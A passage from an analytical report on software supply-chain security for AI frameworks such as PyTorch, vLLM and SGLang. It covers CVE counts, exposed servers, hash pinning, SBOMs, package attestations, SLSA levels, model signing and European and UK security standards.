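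The researchers also ran two fuzzers that use language models to write test programs. Together, the fuzzers found 20 bugs, only one of which PHOENIX also found. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. Applying the same formula to PHOENIX's 31 bugs and the fuzzers' 20 gives an estimate of 31 × 20 ÷ 1 = 620 bugs in PyTorch. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single shared bug and assumes that both methods are equally likely to find any given bug. The two fuzzers overlapped much more with each other. They found 12 and 15 bugs, with 7 in common, which gives an estimate of only 26. A project that relied on fuzzers alone might therefore think it had found most of its bugs, because the estimate would leave out those that fuzzers can't reach.

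### Why CVE counts mislead

CVE counts are an unreliable way to compare frameworks because they depend heavily on how hard people have looked, and a package that nobody examines has no entries. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, collected 890 vulnerabilities in the packages that 52 open language models use. Of the 239 disclosed in 2021, 200 were in TensorFlow, an older framework from Google. One TensorFlow update fixed 117 low-severity vulnerabilities at once. TensorFlow's count was probably high because people were searching it unusually thoroughly, not because it had suddenly become much worse.

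The count also depends on what maintainers accept as a flaw. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, has no built-in password protection. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) lists repeated attempts to add it. In September 2024 Ollama's founder rejected working code for a login and told users to put a separate program in front of the server instead. By this reasoning, which resembles Anyscale's defence of Ray, an open Ollama server is working as designed, so there is no flaw to record. A project that accepts such reports can have more CVE entries than Ollama and still be safer to use.

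The count can vary widely even for a single piece of research. GRIEF found 15 flaws by the researchers' count and 10 by the developers' count, and two had CVE numbers at the time. As AI makes searching easier, CVE counts will probably rise even for frameworks that are becoming safer, because maintainers can fix only the flaws that someone has found.

### How quickly people install fixes

Liu, Hu and colleagues found that half of the vulnerabilities in their collection went undisclosed for more than 56 months after they entered the code, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages. This is weak evidence about today's inference frameworks, because 71% of the vulnerabilities are in TensorFlow, the website toolkit Django and the server-management tool Ansible. The inference framework vLLM, first released in 2023, has existed for less than 56 months.

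Package maintainers had prepared a fix for 69% of the vulnerabilities by the time they became public. Another 28% got a fix afterwards, typically within 25 days, and 3% never got one.

The developers who use the packages were less reliable. When the language-model projects did update a package to remove a vulnerability, half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release. But only 9 of the 52 projects had accepted any security-related changes, so the 11-day figure covers only a diligent minority. Of the 33 projects that listed the package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. This overstates the problem somewhat, because some projects accept a range of versions and an installer normally picks the newest. Among requirements for one exact version, which leave the installer no choice, about 20% specified a vulnerable one.

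Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, studied 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and the 8,862 libraries they use. The researchers matched the libraries to 1,229 CVE entries and found that 49% of the applications depended on a library with a known vulnerability. About 70% of those applications could have reduced their risk by updating.

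These figures don't mean that attackers could break into half of the applications. Pillow, the image library, had 36 critical vulnerabilities, more than any other library, but an application that never opens images from strangers may not be at risk from them. Nearly two thirds of the applications had 50 likes or fewer, so many were probably small demonstrations that nobody maintained, and companies may well update their software faster.

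Both studies examined lists of required packages, not servers in use. There is only indirect evidence about servers. For example, attackers exploited Ray's browser flaw nine months after its disclosure, which they would have had little reason to do if everyone had updated.

### Attention to supply-chain risks before 2025

In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) measured how often developers discussed protections against supply-chain attacks. They used two OpenAI models to search 549,635 issues and proposed changes from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub. Their data end on 31 October 2024, before the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM, so developers' attitudes may have changed since.

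Framework developers discussed supply-chain protections less often than developers of the software built on frameworks. The topic came up in 1.4% of PyTorch's discussions, 1.8% of TensorFlow's and 0.9% of Keras's, compared with 4.1% for Gradio and 4.5% for Streamlit, which are tools for building applications. The percentages for fifty popular Linux-related projects varied similarly, so machine-learning developers as a whole were no less attentive to these protections than others.

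How often developers discuss a protection is a poor measure of security, because they can discuss it once, adopt it and never mention it again. Many of the discussions were also about goals other than security, such as pinning package versions so that experiments would give the same results each time.

The researchers found that PyTorch accepted a markedly smaller share of security proposals than most of the other projects did. Two of the rejected proposals would have removed optional dependencies for "supply chain attack risk reduction", and a maintainer replied that removing one of these packages would add little value. That is reasonable for a single package, since removing one of the 200 packages in the earlier example, each with a 0.1% yearly risk, lowers the total risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But a project that applies the same reasoning to every package will keep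 all 200.

### Servers open to the internet

In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. An endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before it lets a web request through. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because a program without such a gate can still have its own login page.

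In an earlier and much larger count, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found 320,102 public services in April 2025. They searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for standard port numbers, page titles and other signs of 15 programs. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of the services, vLLM for 6,077, llama.cpp for 4,234 and Ray Serve for 365. Many of the rest were chat interfaces and programming notebooks, which are not frameworks. The method misses any server that shows none of the expected signs.

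The difference between the two totals therefore doesn't show that exposure has fallen. Even counts of the same program differ. SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, while LeakIX found 12,000 in February 2026. Differences in method probably explain most of this gap, since few operators are likely to have closed their servers in the meantime.

The security company Intruder tested exposed Ollama servers that listed a model by sending them the prompt "Hello" to see which would answer a stranger. An attacker learns more from a reply than from a port number. The danger also depends on what the model can reach. According to SC Media, 48% of the Ollama servers in the SentinelLABS and Censys count supported tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run code or fetch data.

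A login helps only if strangers can't guess the password. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reported that Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, 294 of which accepted the example administrator key. The key gave access to the operators' credentials for AI providers and, in Wiz's tests, also made it possible to get into cloud accounts. A survey that checked only whether a gateway asked for a key would have counted all 294 as protected.

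## Do ordinary supply-chain practices cover frameworks?

Most organisations defend against tampered or outdated software by pinning the exact files they install, checking who published those files and listing the components inside. These practices apply to frameworks too, but they miss some of the code inside a framework. PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang also do not yet use the strongest of these practices on PyPI. The practices cover only how a framework reaches a machine, so a genuine, fully documented and correctly signed copy of PyTorch 2.5.1 still has the TorchScript flaw.

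### Pinning a file by its hash

An operator who pins a version tells the installer to accept only that version, such as torch 2.15.0. For stronger protection, the operator can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from every byte of the file. Changing one byte produces an unrelated code, and SHA-256, the usual method, has about 10^77 possible codes, so an attacker has no realistic chance of finding a malicious file with the same code as a genuine one. pip recalculates the hash of each download and rejects the file if the codes differ. Once an operator lists a hash for one package, pip requires one for every dependency too.

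PyPI publishes a SHA-256 hash for each file it hosts. PyTorch 2.15.0 has 28 files, for different combinations of operating system, processor and Python version. An organisation with Windows laptops and Linux servers on two kinds of processor needs at least three hashes for this package. Tools generate the lists of hashes automatically, so this is a small burden.

Checking a recorded hash would have blocked the fake torchtriton package, because its file differed from PyTorch's. But people install nightly builds to get the newest files, so few of the victims would have had an earlier hash to check against.

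Checking a file's hash confirms that it is the same file that was recorded, but not that the file is safe. If an operator's tool writes the list of hashes while a malicious release is on PyPI, it records the malicious file's hash, and every later check succeeds. The unofficial Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* makes this point about attackers who uploaded releases directly to PyPI, where the malicious files had valid hashes. An operator who keeps an old hash avoids tampering in later releases but also keeps the old version's flaws. vLLM has a release every two weeks, so an operator who wants the fixes has to accept new hashes about 26 times a year, and those hashes give no reason to trust the new files.

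Waiting a few days before accepting any release would have avoided both of LiteLLM's malicious releases, which PyPI quarantined within two hours. But the wait also delays security fixes.

### What an SBOM can miss

An SBOM gives the name and version of each component, and often its licence, hash and relationship to the others. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. When somebody discloses a flaw in a library, an operator can search their systems' SBOMs for that library instead of inspecting every machine.

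The search works only for components that the SBOM tool found. For Python software, SBOM tools mainly read the metadata of installed packages, which names other Python packages. Frameworks also contain a lot of code in C++ and other languages. Python's usual package format, the wheel, is an archive that the installer only unpacks, so developers have to compile this code in advance and include the resulting libraries, which the wheel's metadata has no place to list.

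The security company Endor Labs named these hidden components "phantom dependencies". Larson (2025), in *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, demonstrated the problem using Pillow, the image library that vLLM uses. Pillow's wheel contains 16 compiled libraries, and two common scanners, OSV-Scanner and Syft, found none of them. One of the 16 is libwebp, which had a flaw that attackers were exploiting in 2023 and could reach through Pillow. An operator who searched such a scanner's output for libwebp would have found nothing and might have concluded that their servers were safe.

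Larson checked the 5,000 most popular packages on PyPI for libraries that auditwheel, a common build tool, had copied in, and found them in 212 packages. This is a minimum, since developers can also bundle code in ways that this check does not detect.

Python now has a general way to show scanners which libraries a package bundles. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) proposed that a package carry its own SBOM in a reserved folder, where scanners can read it. Python's developers accepted the standard in April 2025. A test version of auditwheel wrote the SBOM for Pillow automatically, and a scanner then found the bundled libraries. *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* (sethmlarson.dev) reports that more than 300 projects were shipping this data and that auditwheel had adopted the standard.

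PyTorch's bundled libraries are harder to list than Pillow's. Its build instructions for Linux call for a static copy of MKL, Intel's mathematics library. The build merges a static library's code into PyTorch's own binaries, so there is no separate file for auditwheel to copy or for a scanner to find. PyTorch's developers would have to record the library themselves. Chainguard, a company that sells rebuilt versions of open-source packages, tried to reproduce the official PyTorch wheels. According to Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard*, its engineers expected a straightforward job but first had to work out which optional libraries the official build included. They started from a PyTorch command that prints the build settings. An outsider writing an SBOM for PyTorch would also have to work out which libraries the build included.

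Copied source code is harder still to track. SGLang reused code from six projects, including vLLM, LightLLM and FlashInfer, according to its PyPI page. Pasting a file from vLLM into SGLang doesn't create a dependency on vLLM, so a normal SBOM has no entry for it. An operator who learned of a pickle flaw in vLLM would search for vLLM and miss the same lines in SGLang, as could have happened with ShadowMQ. SPDX can describe single files and parts of files, but someone has to know and record where the code came from. Searching the source code for the dangerous function is more reliable.

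SBOMs also leave out configuration. An entry for Ray 2.52.0 shows that the browser flaw is fixed, but not whether the operator has turned on token authentication.

### Signatures, trusted publishing and attestations

A digital signature adds an identity to a hash. The publisher combines the file's hash with a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. PyPI once accepted signatures made with PGP, an older system, but no longer does. The security company Trail of Bits worked with PyPI on a replacement that is easier to use and that PyPI itself can verify (*Attestations*, 2024).

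The replacement builds on trusted publishing, which works like this:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI once which repository may publish the package, and which automated workflow in it.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub or another build service gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. PyPI compares the statement with the maintainer's setting and issues a token that soon expires and works only for that project.
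4. The workflow uploads the files with this token.

With Trusted Publishing, a project no longer has a permanent token that attackers could steal. About 45,000 projects had set it up by November 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). The package indexes for JavaScript, Rust and Ruby have adopted the same method.

The workflow can also sign an attestation, a statement about the file that PyPI stores beside it. The Sigstore service gives the workflow a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no stored signing key to steal either. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log. Projects that use PyPI's official upload action for GitHub get attestations by default, according to PyPI's *Producing attestations*.

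PyPI accepts two types of attestation. PyPI's *Attestation internals* explains that a publish attestation attests to which workflow published a file, while SLSA provenance links the file to its source. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, SLSA provenance includes the repository, the exact commit (a saved state of the source code) and details of the build.

The publish attestation for version 5.8.0 of Hugging Face's *Transformers* identifies the workflow as release.yml in Hugging Face's own repository. It also records the commit the workflow ran from, the label v5.8.0, and that GitHub hosted the machine. A suspicious user could fetch that commit and compare it with the published files.

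An attestation doesn't show that the workflow's inputs were trustworthy. Like the signature on LiteLLM's October release, it can be genuine even when the release is malicious. PyPI marks attested files with a green checkmark, and the EuroPython talk *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (July 2026) addressed whether people can trust it. They can trust it to show where a file came from, but PyPI warns that it does not audit packages.

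Attestations are more useful for spotting a change in how a project publishes its releases. Python's newer lock files, which record the exact packages in an installation, can also record each package's publisher. If a project has always published from one workflow and a new release has no attestation, the difference appears when the operator updates the lock file. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that this would have alerted users to malicious releases that attackers uploaded directly, if the project had already been using attestations.

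### The frameworks' own releases

PyPI shows whether each release used trusted publishing and came with attestations. The table gives one release each of four frameworks and two packages that people often install with them. The entry for JAX comes from its *Transformable numerical computing at scale*, and the last entry comes from XGrammar's *Efficient, Flexible and Portable Structured Generation*. vLLM can use XGrammar to keep a model's answers in a required format.

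| Release | Trusted publishing | Attestations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch 2.15.0 | No | No |
| vLLM 0.29.0 | No | No |
| SGLang 1.0.0 | No | No |
| JAX 0.12.1 | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face Transformers 5.8.0 | Yes | Yes |
| XGrammar 0.1.31 | Yes | Yes |

The maintainers of PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang therefore presumably still upload with stored PyPI tokens. Anyone who stole one could bypass the official pipeline, as LiteLLM's attackers did in March. Users would also be less likely to notice, because the genuine releases have no attestations either. An operator can verify the origin of XGrammar but not of vLLM, which is far larger and runs with access to the weights.

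JAX has removed the permanent token but publishes no attestations, so requiring only trusted publishing would not guarantee a record that users can check.

This doesn't cover all of the projects' signing, since they may sign Docker images or copies on their own servers. PyTorch also has some excuse for moving slowly, because it has to build 28 files, totalling 9 gigabytes, on many kinds of machine. The vLLM release has three files and the SGLang release has six, so their delay is harder to explain.

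### The SLSA build levels

A project can have attestations and still have a badly protected build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for protecting builds. The current version is 1.2, and SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

| Level | Main requirement | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
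| Build L1 | Publish provenance that shows how the package came about | Against mistakes, since anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | Build on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | Use a platform that keeps builds apart and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

Build L2 would have helped against a direct upload with a stolen token, as long as users checked the provenance. The attacker could still have uploaded a file, but the file would have lacked valid provenance from the build platform.

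Build L3 requires that one run cannot influence another, even within the same project. This should block both the poisoned cache at Ultralytics and the program that Khan and Stawinski left running on a PyTorch build machine.

The attackers who targeted LiteLLM in October changed the build instructions, and a well-isolated build platform would still have carried them out. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate track for source code, which comes closer to addressing this problem. The track's second level covers history and provenance, and its third covers continuous enforcement of technical controls. A project that briefly switches off its approval rule to push a change through would not be enforcing that rule continuously. But if the person who can switch off the rule can also edit the evidence, the third level gives little assurance.

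Even L1 requires a project to give users provenance for its releases. PyPI has none for the PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang releases in the earlier table, so unless the projects supply it elsewhere, those releases do not reach L1. The projects' build machines may be well isolated, but users have no way to check.

Outsiders can check a package without relying on the project's pipeline by rebuilding it from the official source on another machine and comparing the results. This works only if two untampered builds produce identical files, which requires the same compilers, libraries and settings. *PEP 770* allows a package's SBOM to record these. Chainguard's difficulties with PyTorch suggest that outsiders would struggle to reproduce its builds without such a record.

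### Signed models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has extended signing to models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The user checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. One signature can cover the weights, the settings, the tokenizer files used to turn text into tokens, and datasets.

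Developers could instead sign each file with ordinary tools, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives two reasons for a special format. First, if files are signed separately, a user might combine genuine weights with genuine settings from another version. Second, large models take a long time to hash. At one gigabyte a second, hashing 140 gigabytes takes 140 seconds, but a manifest can list hashes for parts of a file, so eight processors could share the work and finish in about 18 seconds.

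The Coalition, an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a file has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Ordinary software signing already includes the first two. The third is useful for models because nobody can learn a model's behaviour by reading its weights.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle repository has also integrated the signing format. These are signs that publishers are adopting signing, but how many users check the signatures is unknown. NVIDIA's packaged inference software, NIM, doesn't encourage checking by default. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM automatically checks downloads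 against checksums, but operators have to verify the signature themselves with a separate program.

A model signature covers the files listed in its manifest, which normally don't include the framework. Verifying the signature therefore doesn't protect against a malicious copy of vLLM loading the model.

A signature prevents a repository or middleman from altering the model unnoticed, but it does not make the file safe to load. Loading a signed pickle still runs the instructions in it, and the Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule that users would have to set separately. Converting a pickle to safetensors changes every hash, so whoever converts it has to sign the result, and users must then trust the converter as well as the original publisher.

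### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials extends an SBOM to models and data. *AIGen* (2026) explains that this is needed because training data determines an AI system's behaviour as much as code does, and an SBOM tracks only code. Both main SBOM formats now support this. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with fields for the model's task, architecture, datasets and limitations. SPDX 3.0 has AI and dataset profiles with similar fields.

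Neither format adds much for describing frameworks. CycloneDX has long had a "framework" component type, and both formats let an author list PyTorch as an ordinary software package that the model depends on, but a document that omits it is still valid.

In practice, the documents contain more information about models than about software. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. It used a tool from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, to generate a CycloneDX document for each model and score it in five categories: required fields, metadata, the model's identity and licence, its model card (a description of its purpose, data and limits), and links to outside material. The required fields were always complete, but limitations, safety assessments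 and environmental information were often missing.

None of the five categories is about the framework, so a document could score highly without naming the software needed to run the model. The researchers generated the documents themselves, so the study shows how much information a tool could collect from public pages, not how widely AI bills of materials are used. Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations publish or ask for them.

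Some research designs go further. *AIBoMGen* (2026) includes machine-learning libraries among the dependencies that a bill of materials should list. According to Erfan and colleagues, the system writes and signs the bill of materials during training, when the software environment is known exactly, instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX 1.5, with separate sections for the model, its software dependencies and the hardware. *AIBoMGen* notes that most comparable tools don't use a standard format, so their output is hard to combine with an organisation's existing SBOMs.

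A document written at training time can list only the frameworks used up to then. For Apertus 1.5, these would include Megatron-LM, FSDP and SGLang. People who download the model may run it with llama.cpp or TensorRT-LLM, and its publisher cannot know which. The model's bill of materials should list the training framework, because a flaw in that framework could have affected the weights. The inference framework should be listed in the SBOM of the system that answers users, which only the integrator or operator can write.

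### Are frameworks a distinct layer of risk?

Frameworks need their own security rules only if general supply-chain practices leave gaps. Few published positions directly address whether they do. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that AI supply chains need new solutions, but its three reasons concern models rather than frameworks: a compromised model can distort decisions on a large scale, its failures are hard to notice, and it may be able to act on its own.

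*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation MITRE, says that existing risk frameworks do not fully address AI, but it answers the new threats with controls from an existing American catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. It divides a system into four elements: environment, AI platform, AI model and AI data. The platform includes the AI software, other applications and the operating system, so it covers training and inference frameworks along with much else. Assessors apply the same controls to each element, often with different guidance.

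*Baseline Security Controls*, from the research institute RAND, is more general. Its only design-phase control for software packages is to use secure repositories that vet what they hold. PyPI does not vet its packages in this sense, so an operator who installs PyTorch directly from PyPI arguably fails the control. An internal repository of checked packages would satisfy it for frameworks and all other packages.

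Arguments for a distinct layer usually include the claim that frameworks treat model files as trusted programs. Historically they have, as PyTorch's security policy says, but this is changing. A recent version of PyTorch can read safetensors files through its normal loading function, although the maintainers still label the feature unstable. The problem is not unique to AI, since office programs also once ran macros in documents from strangers. But hashes, SBOMs and signatures don't restrict what happens when a file opens. Only the framework's developers can do that, and a general supply-chain rule has no reason to mention it.

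Native code on shared accelerators is only a limited reason to hold frameworks to more than ordinary supply-chain practices. Larson found C or C++ in 567 of the 5,000 most popular Python packages, so native code is not unique to frameworks. Sharing is less common, and in tests with GRIEF one user's request corrupted another's answer. Databases also have to keep simultaneous users apart, but a tester would need to know about the cache and the timing of requests to find this flaw.

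Frameworks also have access to a model's weights. RAND recommends protecting weights with encryption and secure enclaves, which are areas of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. The framework needs unencrypted weights to calculate anything, so it has to run inside the enclave, and a tampered copy could leak them from there. Frameworks therefore deserve more protection than most packages, but not a different kind, since a database engine has the same access to a company's records.

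Download counts are one way to test the claim that frameworks are few and widely shared. PyPI Stats' *torch* recorded about 57 million downloads of PyTorch in 30 days in May 2026, or roughly 1,300 a minute. If a tampered release stayed up for 104 minutes, as LiteLLM's did, PyTorch would be downloaded about 137,000 times in that period. There would be fewer victims than downloads, because automated jobs download the same package repeatedly and many are set to download an older version.

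Other packages are far more widely shared, however. Larson counted 11 popular packages, including pip, that use one particular tool to bundle other Python code. Together they get more than 50 billion installs a month, almost 900 times as many as PyTorch. Operators have few alternatives to PyTorch within AI, but it isn't exceptionally common compared with the rest of the software they rely on. Its popularity is therefore a reason to apply the general practices to it early and strictly.

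The opposing case is that unsafe deserialization, missing authentication and stolen credentials are old problems with known remedies. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* supports this, as it found no type of weakness specific to language models. Anyscale's defence of Ray also relied on general measures, such as firewalls and separate clusters.

Ordinary supply-chain practices fully cover stolen credentials, since trusted publishing works the same way for PyTorch as for a calendar program. They also mostly cover missing authentication, as the Redis example showed. The exception is traffic between GPUs, where encryption could take more time than the exchange allows.

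Ordinary supply-chain practices cover deserialization least well. The general advice is never to unpickle data from strangers, but people use frameworks largely to load models that strangers have made. PyTorch took more than two years to change one default, and the change still broke many old checkpoints. Developers can follow the advice for messages between a framework's own processes, since nothing forces them to use pickle there. This fix was well known before ShadowMQ, yet the same flaw later appeared in LMCache. This is evidence that developers overlook general advice, which more specific rules might help with, but it isn't evidence that the problem is new.

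Much of the disagreement depends on whether "distinct" refers to the kinds of weakness frameworks have or to the instructions testers need. The evidence is mostly against frameworks having their own kinds of weakness. There is better evidence that testers need instructions they would not get from general rules, but only for how a framework loads files, separates users' requests, and communicates between machines. For example, an assessor who follows a general rule to authenticate network access may well test vLLM's public port and set a password on it without learning that disaggregated serving has opened another port. A framework's releases and dependencies need the same treatment as those of any other software.

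## What do European, British and American rules require of frameworks?

The main European, British and American rules cover training and inference frameworks only indirectly, through requirements for AI systems, for the machines that run them, or for software in general. Most are voluntary and apply to integrators and operators. The main exception is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is binding and also gives some maintainers duties.

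In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can claim to meet a standard while ignoring every "should".

### The UK code and the ETSI baseline

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of 13 principles for organisations that build or run AI systems. The government intended it as the basis for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps the 13 principles and most of the wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or law requires it.

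Most of the requirements fall on Developers, who create or adapt an AI model or system, and System Operators, who deploy one in their own infrastructure. The team that trained Apertus is clearly a Developer, and a town council with a chatbot is a System Operator. PyTorch's maintainers fit neither definition well, because a framework is neither a model nor a complete AI system. The UK code treats organisations that sell models and components without developing or deploying them as probably out of scope, and refers them to the government's code for ordinary software. That passage, which ETSI left out, seems to be about resellers, so it doesn't settle whether the requirements apply to people who write a framework.

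The standard therefore reaches a framework mainly through the people who use it. These are the provisions that matter most:

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1.2-4 | Developers and operators | Assess the AI security risks of any external component they use |
| 5.2.1-1 | Developers and operators | Keep an inventory of assets and how they depend on each other |
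| 5.2.2-4 | Developers and operators | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
| 5.2.3-1 | Developers and operators | Follow secure software supply-chain processes |
| 5.2.3-2 | Operators | Justify in writing any component that is poorly documented or secured |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Release hashes for model components they share |
| 5.4.1-1 | Developers | Provide security updates where possible |

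If the town council wants to run vLLM, its staff have to assess the risks, put vLLM in the inventory and decide whether it is well documented and secured. If they think it isn't, they must write down why they are using it anyway, share that document with the chatbot's users, and add other protections. Under the standard, the lack of another supplier can justify the choice.

However, the ETSI standard gives no test for "secured" and leaves the judgement to the organisation. Two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about vLLM, for example. Its PyPI releases have no attestations and a default installation had no authentication, but its maintainers fix flaws and publish a release every two weeks. ETSI refers to a separate guide with examples and another document on assessing conformity, which may narrow the disagreement.

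The requirement to release hashes covers only "model components", so a laboratory that publishes weights must publish their hashes, but the clause doesn't mention the framework that will load them. The standard also has no provision on executable file formats or on which network ports a program opens by default. Its closest provision on settings, 5.1.3-1.1, requires the threats to be reviewed again whenever someone introduces or changes a configuration option. An operator who switched on vLLM's disaggregated serving would have to do this review. A competent reviewer should notice the new port, but an operator could easily do the review badly and still have the paperwork.

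### ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms

A second ETSI document deals much more directly with the machines that run frameworks. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, is a voluntary specification for people who design such platforms for data centres and smaller sites near users. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a baseline for platforms that host both training and inference.

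The framework is part of the platform. Clause 4 divides a platform into hardware, basic software such as the operating system, and an "application enabling layer". It places "different types of deep learning framework" in this last layer, along with development kits and management software. PyTorch is therefore inside the boundary. vLLM and SGLang probably are too, although the specification doesn't define "deep learning framework" or mention inference servers. (Elsewhere in the text, "framework" means the security design as a whole, which makes a search for the word confusing.)

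But the requirements all apply to the platform, not to the framework by itself, so a designer can often meet them with other parts. For example, a platform "shall" allow only identified, authenticated and authorised parties to use its resources. An open Ray cluster on the internet would clearly fail this requirement. The designer could fix this by turning on Ray's token authentication or by putting a login in front of an unchanged Ray, which is the division of responsibility Anyscale favoured.

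#### Access, secure boot and traffic

The specification bans remote access to root accounts and requires manufacturers to disable physical debugging ports. It also requires secure boot. Typically, the first code to run comes from protected hardware and checks the next piece of software before starting it. Each piece then does the same for the next until the operating system is running. This prevents the machine from starting an operating system that an attacker has altered on the disk.

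Secure boot normally finishes long before Python starts, so it would not have detected LiteLLM's malicious version, which ran whenever Python did. An informative annex, which contains no requirements, describes a module that should protect the integrity of program code in the upper layers as well. A platform should also be able to check a model's integrity before running it, but this is only a recommendation.

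ETSI requires the platform to protect AI data "transmitted to and from the platform" and to exchange it only with authenticated parties. It says a platform's computing resources can be a single server or a whole cluster. In a cluster, messages between machines arguably never leave the platform, so this requirement may not cover them. The ShadowMQ family of flaws affected such messages. Another clause recommends protecting the link between a machine's CPU and its accelerators by encryption or isolation, but it doesn't cover the pickled messages that one Python process sends another.

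#### Keeping tenants apart

A platform must offer a service that isolates accelerators, so that customers who share a GPU cannot use each other's memory or exceed their quotas. It should enforce this isolation in hardware where possible. The detailed requirements are labelled as an example, although examples are not normally binding.

This kind of isolation protects two companies that rent halves of one GPU, but not two people who send questions to the same copy of vLLM, because they share a process, a model and a cache. Splitting the GPU would not have prevented the corrupted answers in the GRIEF tests. The specification also recommends isolating prompts and data from each other, but the stated purpose is to stop injection attacks, in which text from one source changes how the model treats text from another. A tester who followed this recommendation would have no particular reason to look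 for stale cache entries.

#### Recovering a training run

A platform that trains models must be able to detect a failure or attack at the chip, server and network levels, and then resume the run. The specification requires recovery to the moment of the failure, which is stricter than common practice. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs that saves a checkpoint every hour loses an average of half an hour's work per failure, or 500 GPU-hours.

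Automatic recovery loads a checkpoint without anyone inspecting it first. This is risky after an attack, because the attacker could have altered the file. The recovery clause doesn't require the checkpoint to be verified, although another clause recommends a service that checks models and other AI assets before use. PyTorch's restricted loading mode would reduce the risk, but someone who read only the recovery clause wouldn't know to ask for it.

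#### Logs and the Model BoM

Platforms must log events that concern AI assets and keep unauthorised people from accessing the logs. They should also make tampering with the logs impossible or detectable. This is a sensible precaution, given that LiteLLM's attackers deleted their traces from the build system. However, the specification covers the computing platform and not the pipeline that builds its software.

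A Model BoM, or model bill of materials, is ETSI's version of the AI bill of materials. It lists what went into a model, such as the training and test data, any earlier model it started from, its structure and its measured accuracy. The platform should provide a service that protects this list:

1. The training program sends information about the model to the service.
2. The service hashes or signs the information with a key that the platform protects.
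3. It returns a manifest that anyone can later use to check that the information has not changed.

The manifest proves that the record is the one the training program sent, but not that the record was true or complete. ETSI describes the Model BoM as a list of everything relevant to training, which ought to include the training framework, but none of its examples includes one. The format is outside the specification's scope.

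ETSI also warns that a detailed list helps attackers find weak points, and suggests dividing it into public and private items. An attacker who knows the exact version of PyTorch, for example, can look up its flaws. But a customer needs the same information to check whether a model came from a vulnerable framework, and would have to ask for access if it were private.

#### Patches and reports

For vulnerability handling, TS 104 033 relies on another ETSI standard, EN 303 645, which sets baseline security requirements for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Its rules on reporting flaws, updating software and closing unused network interfaces are also reasonable for a GPU cluster, but others concern consumers' consent and built-in sensors. An annex to TS 104 033 reproduces the consumer standard's checklist with the answer columns blank, so designers must decide for themselves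 which items apply.

Another annex matches the specification to EN 304 223, and the treatment of frameworks is weakest here. Under the provision on secure software supply chains, the annex lists only the Model BoM service, which is optional and records how a model was produced. An operator couldn't use it to check whether the platform's copy of vLLM came from vLLM's developers. The annex matches nothing to the provisions on disclosure policies or security updates.

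### The Cyber Resilience Act

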